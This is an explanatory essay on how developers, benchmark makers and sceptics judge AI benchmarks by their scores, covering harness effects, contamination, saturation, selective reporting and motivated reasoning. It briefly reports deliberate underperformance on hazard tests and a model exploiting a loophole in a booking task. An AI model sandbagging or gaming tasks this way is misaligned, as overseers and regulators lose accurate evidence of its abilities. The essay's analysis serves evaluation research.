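# Judging AI benchmarks by their results, and how to prevent it

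## What it means to judge a benchmark by its result

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, trace the word to land surveying, where a groove cut into a surface marked a fixed point for measuring heights. AI benchmarks range from school arithmetic to fixing bugs in real software. Developers, the organisations that build and release AI models, publish benchmark scores in launch announcements and in system cards, which report the tests they ran on a model. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that scores also appear in regulatory filings, and Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to matter a great deal when European regulators decide which models carry systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

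Judging a benchmark by its result means using its score to decide whether it is a good benchmark. Much depends on whether people accept a particular benchmark, and they often decide after seeing the score. Depending on the result they hoped for, people call a test irrelevant or broken while systems fail it and a milestone once they succeed, or the reverse.

### How a score comes about

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single problem with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at it, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. The model only produces text, so other software, called the harness (or "scaffold"), gives it the problem, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and ends the attempt. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines the harness by three procedures, which determine what input the model receives, how its actions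 take effect and when the attempt ends. The grader then turns the record of the attempt into a number, usually between 0 and 1, and the average over all tasks is the score.

A score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write it as B(M, H), the benchmark score of model M under harness H, and give figures to show that H matters. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, six leading models run under one standard harness scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under that harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own, a larger gap of 9.5 points. The connection between harness and benchmark can also matter. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4%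 with a full one.

Some benchmarks are less sensitive than this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agreed across different harnesses. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, with wide margins of error on both. A reader who doesn't know how sensitive a benchmark is can trust only comparisons between scores obtained on the same tasks with the same harness and scoring.

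The choice of scoring rule also affects the result. Suppose a system succeeds in three attempts out of four on every task. It scores about 98% if the rule requires at least one success in three attempts, but about 42% if it requires three. Anthropic recommends the lenient rule for tools where one good answer is enough and the strict one for products that have to work every time. This is sensible, but someone still has to choose, and if they do so after seeing the results, they can pick the rule that gives the score they prefer.

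### What a score is evidence for

A benchmark score matters mainly as evidence of an ability wider than solving the particular problems on the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks the inference from score to ability into steps. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A claim about reasoning that is based on the score depends on every one of these steps. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures, and it can fail at any step. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that the claim is often about mathematical reasoning,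 while the test measures accuracy at answering maths problems.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for a high score to indicate wider ability: the model must have learned the intended concept rather than an accidental pattern in the questions, and its developers must not have trained it on the test. The presence of test questions or answers in the training data is called contamination. Contamination is hard for outsiders to prove because developers seldom publish their training data, but a model's answers can show signs of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a finding that when one answer option was hidden on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's GPT-4 guessed the missing option correctly 57% of the time. This suggests contamination but does not prove it, because some options may be guessable from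 the others.

Benchmark makers often do little to support the inference from a score to the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Where the makers did define what they were measuring, nearly half of the definitions were contested. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers could not agree on what "reasoning" means for an AI system, or whether such systems have a property that deserves the name. When what a benchmark measures has not been settled in advance, people can define it afterwards in whatever way suits the score.

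### The pattern

Someone judges a benchmark by its result when they would have judged the benchmark differently if the score had been different. People who take a benchmark seriously will reasonably think better of a system that passes it, but their opinion of the benchmark itself should not depend on the score.

Suppose a developer tests its new model before launch, and the model scores 81% on repairing faults in real software and 12% on puzzles of an unfamiliar kind. The launch announcement describes the repair test as the closest thing the field has to real engineering work. Asked about the puzzles, a spokesman says that they are artificial, that no customer will ever need one solved, and that the harness presented them in an awkward format. If the scores were swapped, the announcement would very likely praise the puzzles as a measure of reasoning that no model can fake from memory, and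 the spokesman would point out that the repair tasks have been on the public web for three years, so any model may have seen the answers. Yet the repair tasks are public and the puzzles are artificial whichever way the scores fall.

Every complaint in the example may be true, but the developer complains only about the test with the unwelcome score, so the public never hears the equally true complaints about the test that went well.

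Nobody can observe what the speaker would have said if the score had been different. But an outsider can check what the speaker said about the test before the score came in, and how the speaker treats other tests with the same alleged fault. A developer that cited the puzzle test last year, when an earlier model did well on it, will find it harder to justify calling puzzles irrelevant now. Without some such comparison, a single convenient remark is weak evidence that the speaker is judging the test by its result.

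The definition is also too broad, because some verdicts on a test should depend on the score. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task. This is good advice, even though it judges a test by a result. Someone could write the rule down before the run, without mentioning whose model is involved or which result they want, and then apply it to everyone. The definition should exclude such rules and cover only cases where the verdict changes with the score and only the speaker's hopes explain the change.

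The pattern takes three forms. In the developer's form, as in the example, a company dismisses a test its system fails and praises one its system passes.

Someone who doubts that AI systems have a certain ability can judge a test by its result in the opposite direction, praising the test while systems fail it and dismissing it once they pass. The usual examples are historical. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that chess served as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered less. It also says that few people took notice in 2025 when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a human and a machine and must say which is which. According to the article, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence"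 whenever a machine meets the existing definition. This history is weaker evidence of the pattern than it looks, because many of those who prized chess as a test were not the people who later shrugged at it, and a change of opinion across a whole culture does not show that any one person changed their standard.

Developers hope for low scores on safety tests, such as tests of whether a model could help someone break into computer networks. A low score on a coding benchmark leads them to look for broken tasks and a poorly designed harness, but they may put a low score on a hazard test straight into the system card as reassurance. The same technical faults can lower the score on either kind of test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that testers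 who make too little effort to draw out a model's abilities may underestimate what it can do. Anthropic's advice about a task that a model fails a hundred times also applies to tasks that everybody would like the model to fail.

### What resembles the pattern

People also drop benchmarks for good reasons. The most common is saturation, when the best systems all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. *A benchmark is a sensor* likens a test to a sensor that registers differences in ability only over a certain range of difficulty. Above that range, all systems look alike. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the first and fifth best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Suppose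 a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the best model scores 93% and the fifth 90%. To keep very large tests from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, which puts the standard error at about 7 points. R is then about 0.43 and the index about 0.83, which they class as high saturation. If the fifth model scored 60% instead, the index would fall almost to zero.

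By this measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied showed saturation. A flaw in the index is that five models bunched together at 10% also get a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a developer who called such a test "saturated" would be misusing the word. But no step in the calculation depends on who built the models. Retiring a benchmark because it is saturated also doesn't invalidate its old scores. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* declares GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, clearly saturated without retracting anything about what GPQA used to measure. Akhtar and colleagues add that when a valid test is saturated, it can simply mean that AI systems have mastered the task.

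Missing scores are harder to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Top scores on both tests are close to the maximum, so saturation is a fair guess at the reason, but the paper cautions that a developer may leave out a benchmark because of cost or strategy.

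Correcting a real fault in a benchmark is different from judging it by its result. Anthropic's guide describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at the command line. The audit found tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, although the grader looks in only one place. This fault exists whatever any system scores, and fixing it helps or hurts every system alike. A harder case from the same guide is a flight-booking task that Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic says the loophole gave the customer a better result, and it may well be right, but it is also a developer arguing that its own model's failure was really a success. Readers can tell a correction from an excuse by checking whether the developer reviews passes as carefully as failures, since a loophole can produce an undeserved pass as easily as an undeserved fail.

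Passing a test can also be a good reason to change one's mind about what the test measures. *Summits and Goalposts* calls the charge that sceptics keep moving the goalposts "too quick", because some passed tests turn out to have been false summits. Abilities that once seemed sufficient for "understanding" or "creativity" no longer seem so when a machine has them. For example, someone who believed that good chess required general intelligence could learn from Deep Blue that it does not. But if chess never measured general intelligence, then the earlier failures of chess programs were no evidence that machines lacked it. Someone who dismisses the pass but still counts those failures as evidence is judging the test by its result.

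### Why a one-way test cannot inform

A pass on a test should raise a developer's confidence in a system only if a failure would have lowered it, so a developer who counts the passes and explains away the failures is reasoning inconsistently. Suppose someone puts the probability that a system has a certain ability at 0.5, gives it a 0.4 chance of passing a test, and would go up to 0.8 on seeing a pass. Probability theory requires the possible later beliefs, weighted by their chances, to average out at the present one. So 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × x = 0.5, and a failure should lower the belief to x = 0.3. If the person instead explains the failure away and stays at 0.5, the average is 0.62. Before anyone ran the test, they already expected to come out of it more convinced, so the test added nothing to what they had already decided to believe.

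The same is true of a sceptic who accepts low scores and disputes high ones, and of anyone who is reassured by low scores on a safety test but responds to high scores only by criticising the test. Other people also lose information. A customer or regulator who knows that a company will praise any test its model passes can infer from the praise that the model passed, but not whether the test was worth passing.

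### Where a safeguard can act

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, divides an evaluation into three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It helps here to split the last part in two, because people are most tempted to judge a benchmark by its result just after seeing a surprising score.

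The best time to state what the test measures and what each score will mean is before the run, when nobody knows which verdict will be convenient. This is also when to make sure that the test questions have stayed out of the training data. During the run, the work is mostly record-keeping. The International Network asks evaluators to begin with small trial runs, keep full logs, and note the model version and every setting, so that they can check later complaints about the harness against the records. After a surprising score, the safeguard is to search for faults as thoroughly as if the score had been surprising in the other direction. At publication, it is to disclose the harness, the margin of error and the runs that went badly.

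## What the record shows about which benchmarks get praised or dropped

Developers choose which scores go into a launch announcement, so announcements are a natural place to look for this pattern among developers. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined 139 model releases from 11 large developers in 2025. They manually recorded every benchmark named in the main announcements and found 231 different ones, though 27 of the releases named none. They excluded technical documentation because they wanted to know how developers advertise their models to the general public. They then sorted the benchmarks by what the benchmark creators claim to measure and compared those claims with what the developers said about the benchmarks.

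### Few tests in common

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared only in the announcements of a single developer, and 89 (38.5%) in a single release. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases that Baack and colleagues analysed, and the tenth most popular in 24.5%. Someone choosing between two new models will therefore often find few or no tests that both developers reported. This is partly because the releases include models that make images, sound or video, and nobody would expect a speech model and a coding model to share tests.

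Developers' labels for benchmarks are harder to explain innocently. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems that its makers describe as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have presented it as a test of reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" in one release to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" in another, and Alibaba has listed it under "text". Relabelling lets a developer choose the label that best suits its score, but Baack and colleagues could not see when or why developers chose their labels. Programming problems do require reasoning, and some labels may have changed only because someone in marketing rearranged a table. One author assigned the study's own categories and the other two reviewed them, so someone else assigning the categories independently might have reached somewhat different figures.

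Developers had made or helped make 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. Such a developer controls both the test and the decision to publish the score. But it may have built the test because none existed for the ability it cared about. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual recall, ranks eighth in popularity in the study, so rivals evidently thought it worth running.

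None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety or bias. Developers usually keep those results for their technical documents, which the study left out, so their absence is better evidence of what developers advertise than of what they test.

### The scores that nobody printed

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements now serve less as measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices". Their figures are consistent with this conclusion but do not show that developers hide bad scores, because the study recorded which tests appeared in the announcements and did not compare the highlighted scores with the omitted ones. A developer that picked its tests at random could produce a similar spread of tests.

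*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites the study by Baack and colleagues to support the claim that developers publish results on benchmarks where their models do well and leave weaker results undisclosed. The claim is plausible, but Baack and colleagues didn't test it. The example in *GardenBench* doesn't establish it either. Outside researchers measured a Gemini model at 65.22% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but Google had published a score of 71.8%, so the dispute is over the accuracy of a disclosed result.

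Developers also leave tests out of announcements for ordinary reasons, most obviously saturation. That is probably why the newest leading models come without MMLU and MATH-500 scores. The *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* surveyed four such models in August 2026 and also found no scores for them on HumanEval or MBPP, two older tests of writing short programs. India's Sarvam AI still reports results on all four tests, and its scores are high, with its largest model getting 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500. If even a model well behind the leaders scores 98.6, the leaders have little to gain from publishing their own scores.

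When a developer stops publishing its score on a benchmark, the missing score could be a high one, dropped because the benchmark is saturated, or a low one, dropped out of vanity. Outsiders can't tell which from the gap in the table. In the same survey, Claude Opus 5 had the best score on SWE-bench Pro, 79.2%, yet Anthropic had published nothing for it on three other coding benchmarks. The model may have done badly on them, or Anthropic may never have run them. The survey leaves the question open, which seems right.

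A study that could tell these explanations apart is not hard to design. For each model release, researchers would first fix a list of tests, such as every benchmark that the developer or one of its main rivals had highlighted in the previous twelve months. They would run the new model and its rivals on the whole list themselves, with the same harness and scoring, and record where the new model ranked on each test. Only then would they check which tests the developer had highlighted in its announcement. Suppose the model came first or second on 16 of the 20 highlighted tests. If it also did so on about 16 of 20 omitted tests, its scores probably had little influence on which tests the developer highlighted, but if it did so on only 7, they probably had a lot.

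The researchers would have to exclude saturated tests, since rankings among nearly identical scores are mostly noise. They would also have to account for developers possibly training hardest for the tests they mean to advertise, which would produce the same gap without anyone hiding a score. Tests that a developer highlighted for its previous model and then dropped would be the most informative, because the developer evidently cared about them a few months earlier. Much of this work is still possible for the models of 2025, because in 104 of the 139 releases the developer published the model itself, so outsiders can run it today.

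### An exam that survived its audit

Developers did not drop Humanity's Last Exam in the second half of 2025, though they had a good excuse to. The exam has 2,500 very hard academic questions, 41% of them in mathematics. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors had to try each question on several leading models, and that it went to human reviewers only if the models failed. About 13,000 questions got through, from more than 70,000 logged attempts. The best score in the paper is 13.4%, by OpenAI's o3-mini on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that scores were low partly by design.

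Selecting questions that models fail also lets through questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked as failing. Suppose contributors send in 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and the models are marked as failing all 50 of those and 150 of the rest. Then 200 questions go forward, and 25% of them are faulty, compared with 5% of the original 1,000. Human reviewers have to catch the faulty ones, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

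In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse examined 321 of them with its own software and some outside experts. Published research contradicted the official answer in about 30% of cases (FutureHouse's own figure is 29%) and supported it in about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse had an interest in the result because it had been testing its own agent on the exam. The organisers then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Both reviews found a problem, but its estimated size depends on what counts as refuting an answer.

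Later checks also found errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the whole exam, confirming 668 questions as they stood and repairing another 1,143. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong.

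So the errors had been holding scores down, and from July 2025 every developer could have cited a published audit as a reason to ignore a low score, but they did not. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of mentions of the exam in the year's announcements came after the audit. They take this as a sign that criticism of a benchmark's quality has little effect on its popularity. The finding is also evidence against the simplest version of the developer's pattern, in which a company disowns any test that makes its model look weak.

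However, the evidence is not strong. The exam had been public for about six months when the audit appeared, and a little over five months of the year remained, so an even spread would have put slightly under half of the mentions after the audit. New tests also take time to catch on, and nobody knows how many mentions there would have been without the audit. Wrong official answers lower every model's score, so a developer whose model scored 25% could still boast of beating a rival on 20%. Companies often want a score that shows a lead over their competitors, and a hard, faulty test can provide that as well as a sound one.

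Developers were still reporting the exam in 2026. The highest score in the August survey was 64.7%, by Claude Opus 5 with tools. o3-mini scored 13.4% without tools, so the two scores are not comparable.

### The career of one famous score

The announcement figures show what developers select but not what happens to a score after people have celebrated it, so OpenAI's o3 is a useful example. In December 2024, before its release, o3 was tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applying it to a new one. Most people find the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024.

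The o3 results come from *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test. On 100 unpublished puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. By the post's later price estimate, the higher score cost roughly $4,560 a puzzle, while a person would charge about $5. ARC Prize called the result a breakthrough in adapting to unfamiliar tasks. It also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles and that ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it was unclear how much the training had helped.

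OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March, it scored under 3% at both settings.

OpenAI confirmed that the o3 customers could buy was a different model from the one tested in December, with less computing power and adjustments for use in products. OpenAI also had not trained it directly on the puzzles. Its lower scores are fair evidence of how well it performed, but they are poor evidence about the December system. Likewise, the 87.5% score was not a good reason to buy o3 in April, because the system that earned it wasn't for sale.

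ARC Prize left a much better score for the released model off its leaderboard. At the highest reasoning setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. The puzzles it answered first tended to be easier, so the testers reported the figure with a warning not to rely on it.

Did ARC Prize itself move the goalposts? It praised a system for passing its test, said that the pass did not amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability), and brought out a harder test three months later. This is just what a developer would complain of. But in the December post ARC Prize points out that it had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, and that it had said "dozens of times this year" that ARC-AGI was no acid test for AGI. It also wrote, before the new test was out, that o3 might score under 30% on it while a smart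 person would get over 95%. All of these can be checked against dates. (The April result does not confirm the forecast, which concerned the December system with a great deal of computing power.)

ARC Prize also said it would accept that AGI has arrived once people can no longer devise tasks that ordinary humans find easy and AI finds hard. Passing one benchmark cannot meet this standard, which may frustrate developers, but passing a long enough series of them could. Models passed ARC-AGI-2 quickly. The best reported score was 92.5% by August 2026, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 3% in April 2025, and ARC Prize had moved on to ARC-AGI-3.

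### The sceptics' record

The sceptics' version of the pattern has been known for decades as the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described a chorus of critics who greeted each success by saying that it wasn't really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. These observations are anecdotal and come from people close to AI research, who had reason to feel underappreciated. Developers can also cite the AI effect to dismiss any criticism of a test that a system has just passed, but this doesn't answer the criticism, which may be correct.

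The Winograd Schema Challenge can be examined more closely because Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who proposed it in 2012 as an alternative to the Turing test, wrote down what they expected of it. Take the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." A reader knows at once that "it" means the trophy, and that if "big" became "small", "it" would mean the suitcase. Because only one word changes, a machine has little to go on unless it knows something about trophies and suitcases. Levesque and his co-authors meant to choose sentences that a machine could not easily resolve using statistics from large amounts of text. They argued that a machine that answered correctly would very probably be doing what we would call thinking in a person.

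For some years this seemed right. The best entrant in a 2016 competition answered fewer than 60% of its questions correctly, when guessing would have got nearly half right. By 2019 language models trained on large amounts of text had passed 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and others accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that this meant they had acquired common sense.

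A developer could fairly call this a change of verdict after the result, although the title of the 2022 paper at least states the defeat openly. Well before systems reached 90%, however, other researchers had pointed out that word associations alone were enough to answer some of the questions. The challenge also required questions that resist statistical methods, so when systems trained on text statistics solved them, it was reasonable to ask whether the questions had met that requirement. Still, as with chess, the proposers could no longer count the earlier failures as evidence of what machines lacked.

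In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the language-model researcher Samuel Bowman argued that researchers who wanted to counter hype had drifted into making false claims about what AI systems cannot do. One way they do this is by citing a failure after newer systems have overcome it. Researchers showed in 2017 that inserting a distracting sentence into a passage confused the reading-comprehension systems of the day, and years later others still cited the finding as if it described current systems. A company that quotes its December score in April also presents an old result as current.

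Bowman also objected to the misuse of tests built only from questions that some model got wrong. A low score by that model follows from how the test was built, so it is weak evidence of how often the model fails in general. This applies to the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Bowman thought that underclaiming makes researchers less credible when they warn of present harms, and leaves people unprepared for systems that are stronger than they had been told. His examples show that sceptics make such errors, but he did not show or claim that they do so more often than developers exaggerate.

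### One speaker, two verdicts

The best evidence that someone judges a test by its result would be two dated statements they made about the same benchmark, one before the result changed and one after. At least two such pairs are on record, both from the sceptics' side. One is from Davis and Morgenstern, about the Winograd Schema Challenge. The other is from Douglas Hofstadter, who has himself complained that people keep redefining intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

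Neither pair is a clear case of bad faith. Hofstadter said outright that he had been wrong about chess. People remember both pairs because they make good stories, so we can't use them to estimate how common such reversals are.

Baack and colleagues report no such pair from a developer. Their closest example is xAI's relabelling of LiveCodeBench, but the company praised the test under both labels. They were not looking for reversals, and their material would rarely contain one, since launch announcements seldom mention the tests a model did badly on. A developer can drop a test from its next table without comment, whereas a sceptic who has praised a test in print usually has to say there that he has changed his mind.

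## Why organisations and people judge tests by their results

People often know which score they want before anyone has checked whether the test is any good. Developers, benchmark makers, critics and journalists gain from different verdicts, and most of the harm from a wrong one usually falls on other people. Incentives explain only part of the pattern, because even people who are trying to be fair look for faults mainly in results they dislike. Psychologists have measured this tendency in students, journal referees and scientists.

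### What developers gain

A developer gains when the public trusts the tests on which its model did well and ignores the rest. According to research that Eriksson and colleagues reviewed, companies use benchmark scores in their marketing to attract customers and investors and to show that they have beaten their rivals. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) adds that companies also use the scores to impress fellow researchers. In December 2023 Google's chief executive announced that a version of its Gemini model had scored 90.0% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. Mark Zuckerberg soon boasted about the MMLU score of Meta's Llama, which was around 82%.

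Companies may think it worthwhile to make a result look even slightly better. Chan (2024), in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, gives an example from the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI advertised a score of 88.7% on MMLU, which the model reached by reasoning step by step before answering, but compared it with rivals' scores from tests without that technique. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, so its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was 0.4 points rather than 1.9. OpenAI's caption disclosed how it had tested GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had been tested differently.

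Recruitment and launch dates probably add to the pressure. Good researchers can choose their employer, and many would rather join a company that seems to be winning. If a score comes in low a week before the announcement, the staff can postpone the launch, which is the most expensive option, drop the test from the table, or look for something wrong with it, whereas a high score requires no action. Both points are inferences from the developer's position, but these pressures could affect how staff judge a test without anyone ordering a cover-up.

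When a developer overrates a flattering test, much of the harm falls on its customers. The linguist Emily Bender told The Markup that she would not take a medical question to a language model, but that she might if someone presented its score on a medical exam as its credentials. The developer makes the sale first and may lose the customer's trust later. Wrongly dismissing a bad score harms the developer more directly, because its own engineers may leave a real weakness unfixed.

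On hazard tests, by contrast, a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to understate what its model can do. Eriksson and colleagues list deliberate underperformance on such tests among the known problems with benchmarks.

### What benchmark makers gain

Researchers have written a good deal about developers' marketing, but the motives described here for benchmark makers, critics and journalists are mostly inferences from what each group stands to gain.

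People who build a benchmark want others to use it, so they benefit when it is judged sound. Criticism does a benchmark less harm once many people use it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Markup that it is hard to switch away from a widely used benchmark because people want to compare each new model with earlier ones. This may be partly why developers kept reporting results on Humanity's Last Exam after its audit. Maintaining a benchmark also brings little reward because, as Eriksson and colleagues note, machine-learning researchers give work on datasets a lower status than work on models. Checking an old test for errors is dull, and its makers may be embarrassed if they have to announce what they find.

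The maker also has a reason to want the test to stay hard, because developers lose interest in a test that every model passes. A maker who thinks only of keeping the test in use will therefore look harder for loopholes, which let models pass undeservedly, than for wrong official answers, which keep scores down. But the maker can also benefit when a famous model succeeds, since that can bring the test a lot of publicity, and the maker can follow it with a harder version.

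A benchmark maker may also take money from a developer whose models it tests, as Epoch AI did from OpenAI for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. This gives the maker a reason to avoid verdicts that would annoy its funder. If the maker defends a bad test, developers waste effort improving a meaningless score, and the score misleads customers and regulators who rely on it to judge the models.

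Benchmark makers sometimes speak against their own interests. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a scene. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, told The Markup that "we kind of just made these benchmarks up". Maarten Sap, who helped create another benchmark, called the field's tests "pretty fundamentally broken". Zellers may have found it easier to be candid because HellaSwag was by then five years old.

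### What critics and journalists gain

Critics known for saying that AI systems cannot do something benefit if people trust the tests that systems fail and distrust the ones they pass. Enthusiasts who have predicted rapid progress benefit from the opposite. When critics are wrong, their reputations suffer only if someone remembers what they said, but the public may be unprepared for what AI systems can do. Samuel Bowman raised this worry about underclaiming.

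Journalists need a story, and they can get one by hailing a model's results or by dismissing the tests. Chan quotes a headline about Claude 3's claimed "near-human" abilities, and The Markup's own headline reported that experts think the tests are "close to meaningless". A two-point gain on a decent test with a wide margin of error makes a much weaker story. Exaggeration in either direction misleads readers. After OpenAI boasted that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, Narayanan recalled, many people thought AI was about to replace lawyers, although answering bar exam questions is not what lawyers do at work.

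### How honest people find faults on one side only

Chan is severe about press releases, but he does not think these incentives lead many people to lie about benchmarks. He writes that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate deception and that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct.

In one of Chan's examples, Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and compared it with the scores OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where researchers had tested both. Anthropic's report did mention in a footnote that some Microsoft researchers claimed higher scores for GPT-4, and cleverer prompts seemed a possible explanation. Chan read the researchers' code and found that they had used the newer model, with no special prompts. He considers Anthropic's choice of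 figures reasonable, and nobody can know whether its staff would have read the code if Opus had come out behind. But people have little reason to check someone else's code when the comparison already favours them.

Ziva Kunda, in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. Benchmarks make this easy because many have real faults, so someone who wants to reject a low score can often find an objection just by looking for one. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people ask whether they can believe a welcome claim, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one.

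The best-known experiment on this is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They chose 48 Stanford undergraduates with firm views on capital punishment, half for and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion. The students then rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8. Both groups gave the study that supported their view a higher rating, by 3.1 points among supporters of the death penalty and 1.8 among opponents.

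Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with 118 people online and found gaps of 3.24 and 2.81 points. They reject the original experiment's more famous conclusion, that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. Lord and colleagues had no control group, because they showed every student the same mixture, and they relied on the students' own reports of how their opinions had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial bias in how people judged essays, but they observed polarisation in people's reports of how their own attitudes had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, called polarisation "real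 but infrequent".

So people reliably rate evidence as worse when it is unwelcome, but they do not necessarily ignore it. A developer's staff could call a benchmark badly made and still lower their opinion of the model after a poor score. Outsiders would hear the complaint but might never learn that the staff had changed their minds.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, tried to explain the lower ratings. They proposed that reading an argument automatically brings one's existing beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader searches memory for material against it before judging it, and whatever the reader finds lowers the rating. If the argument fits them, the reader judges it without a comparable search and so misses its weaknesses.

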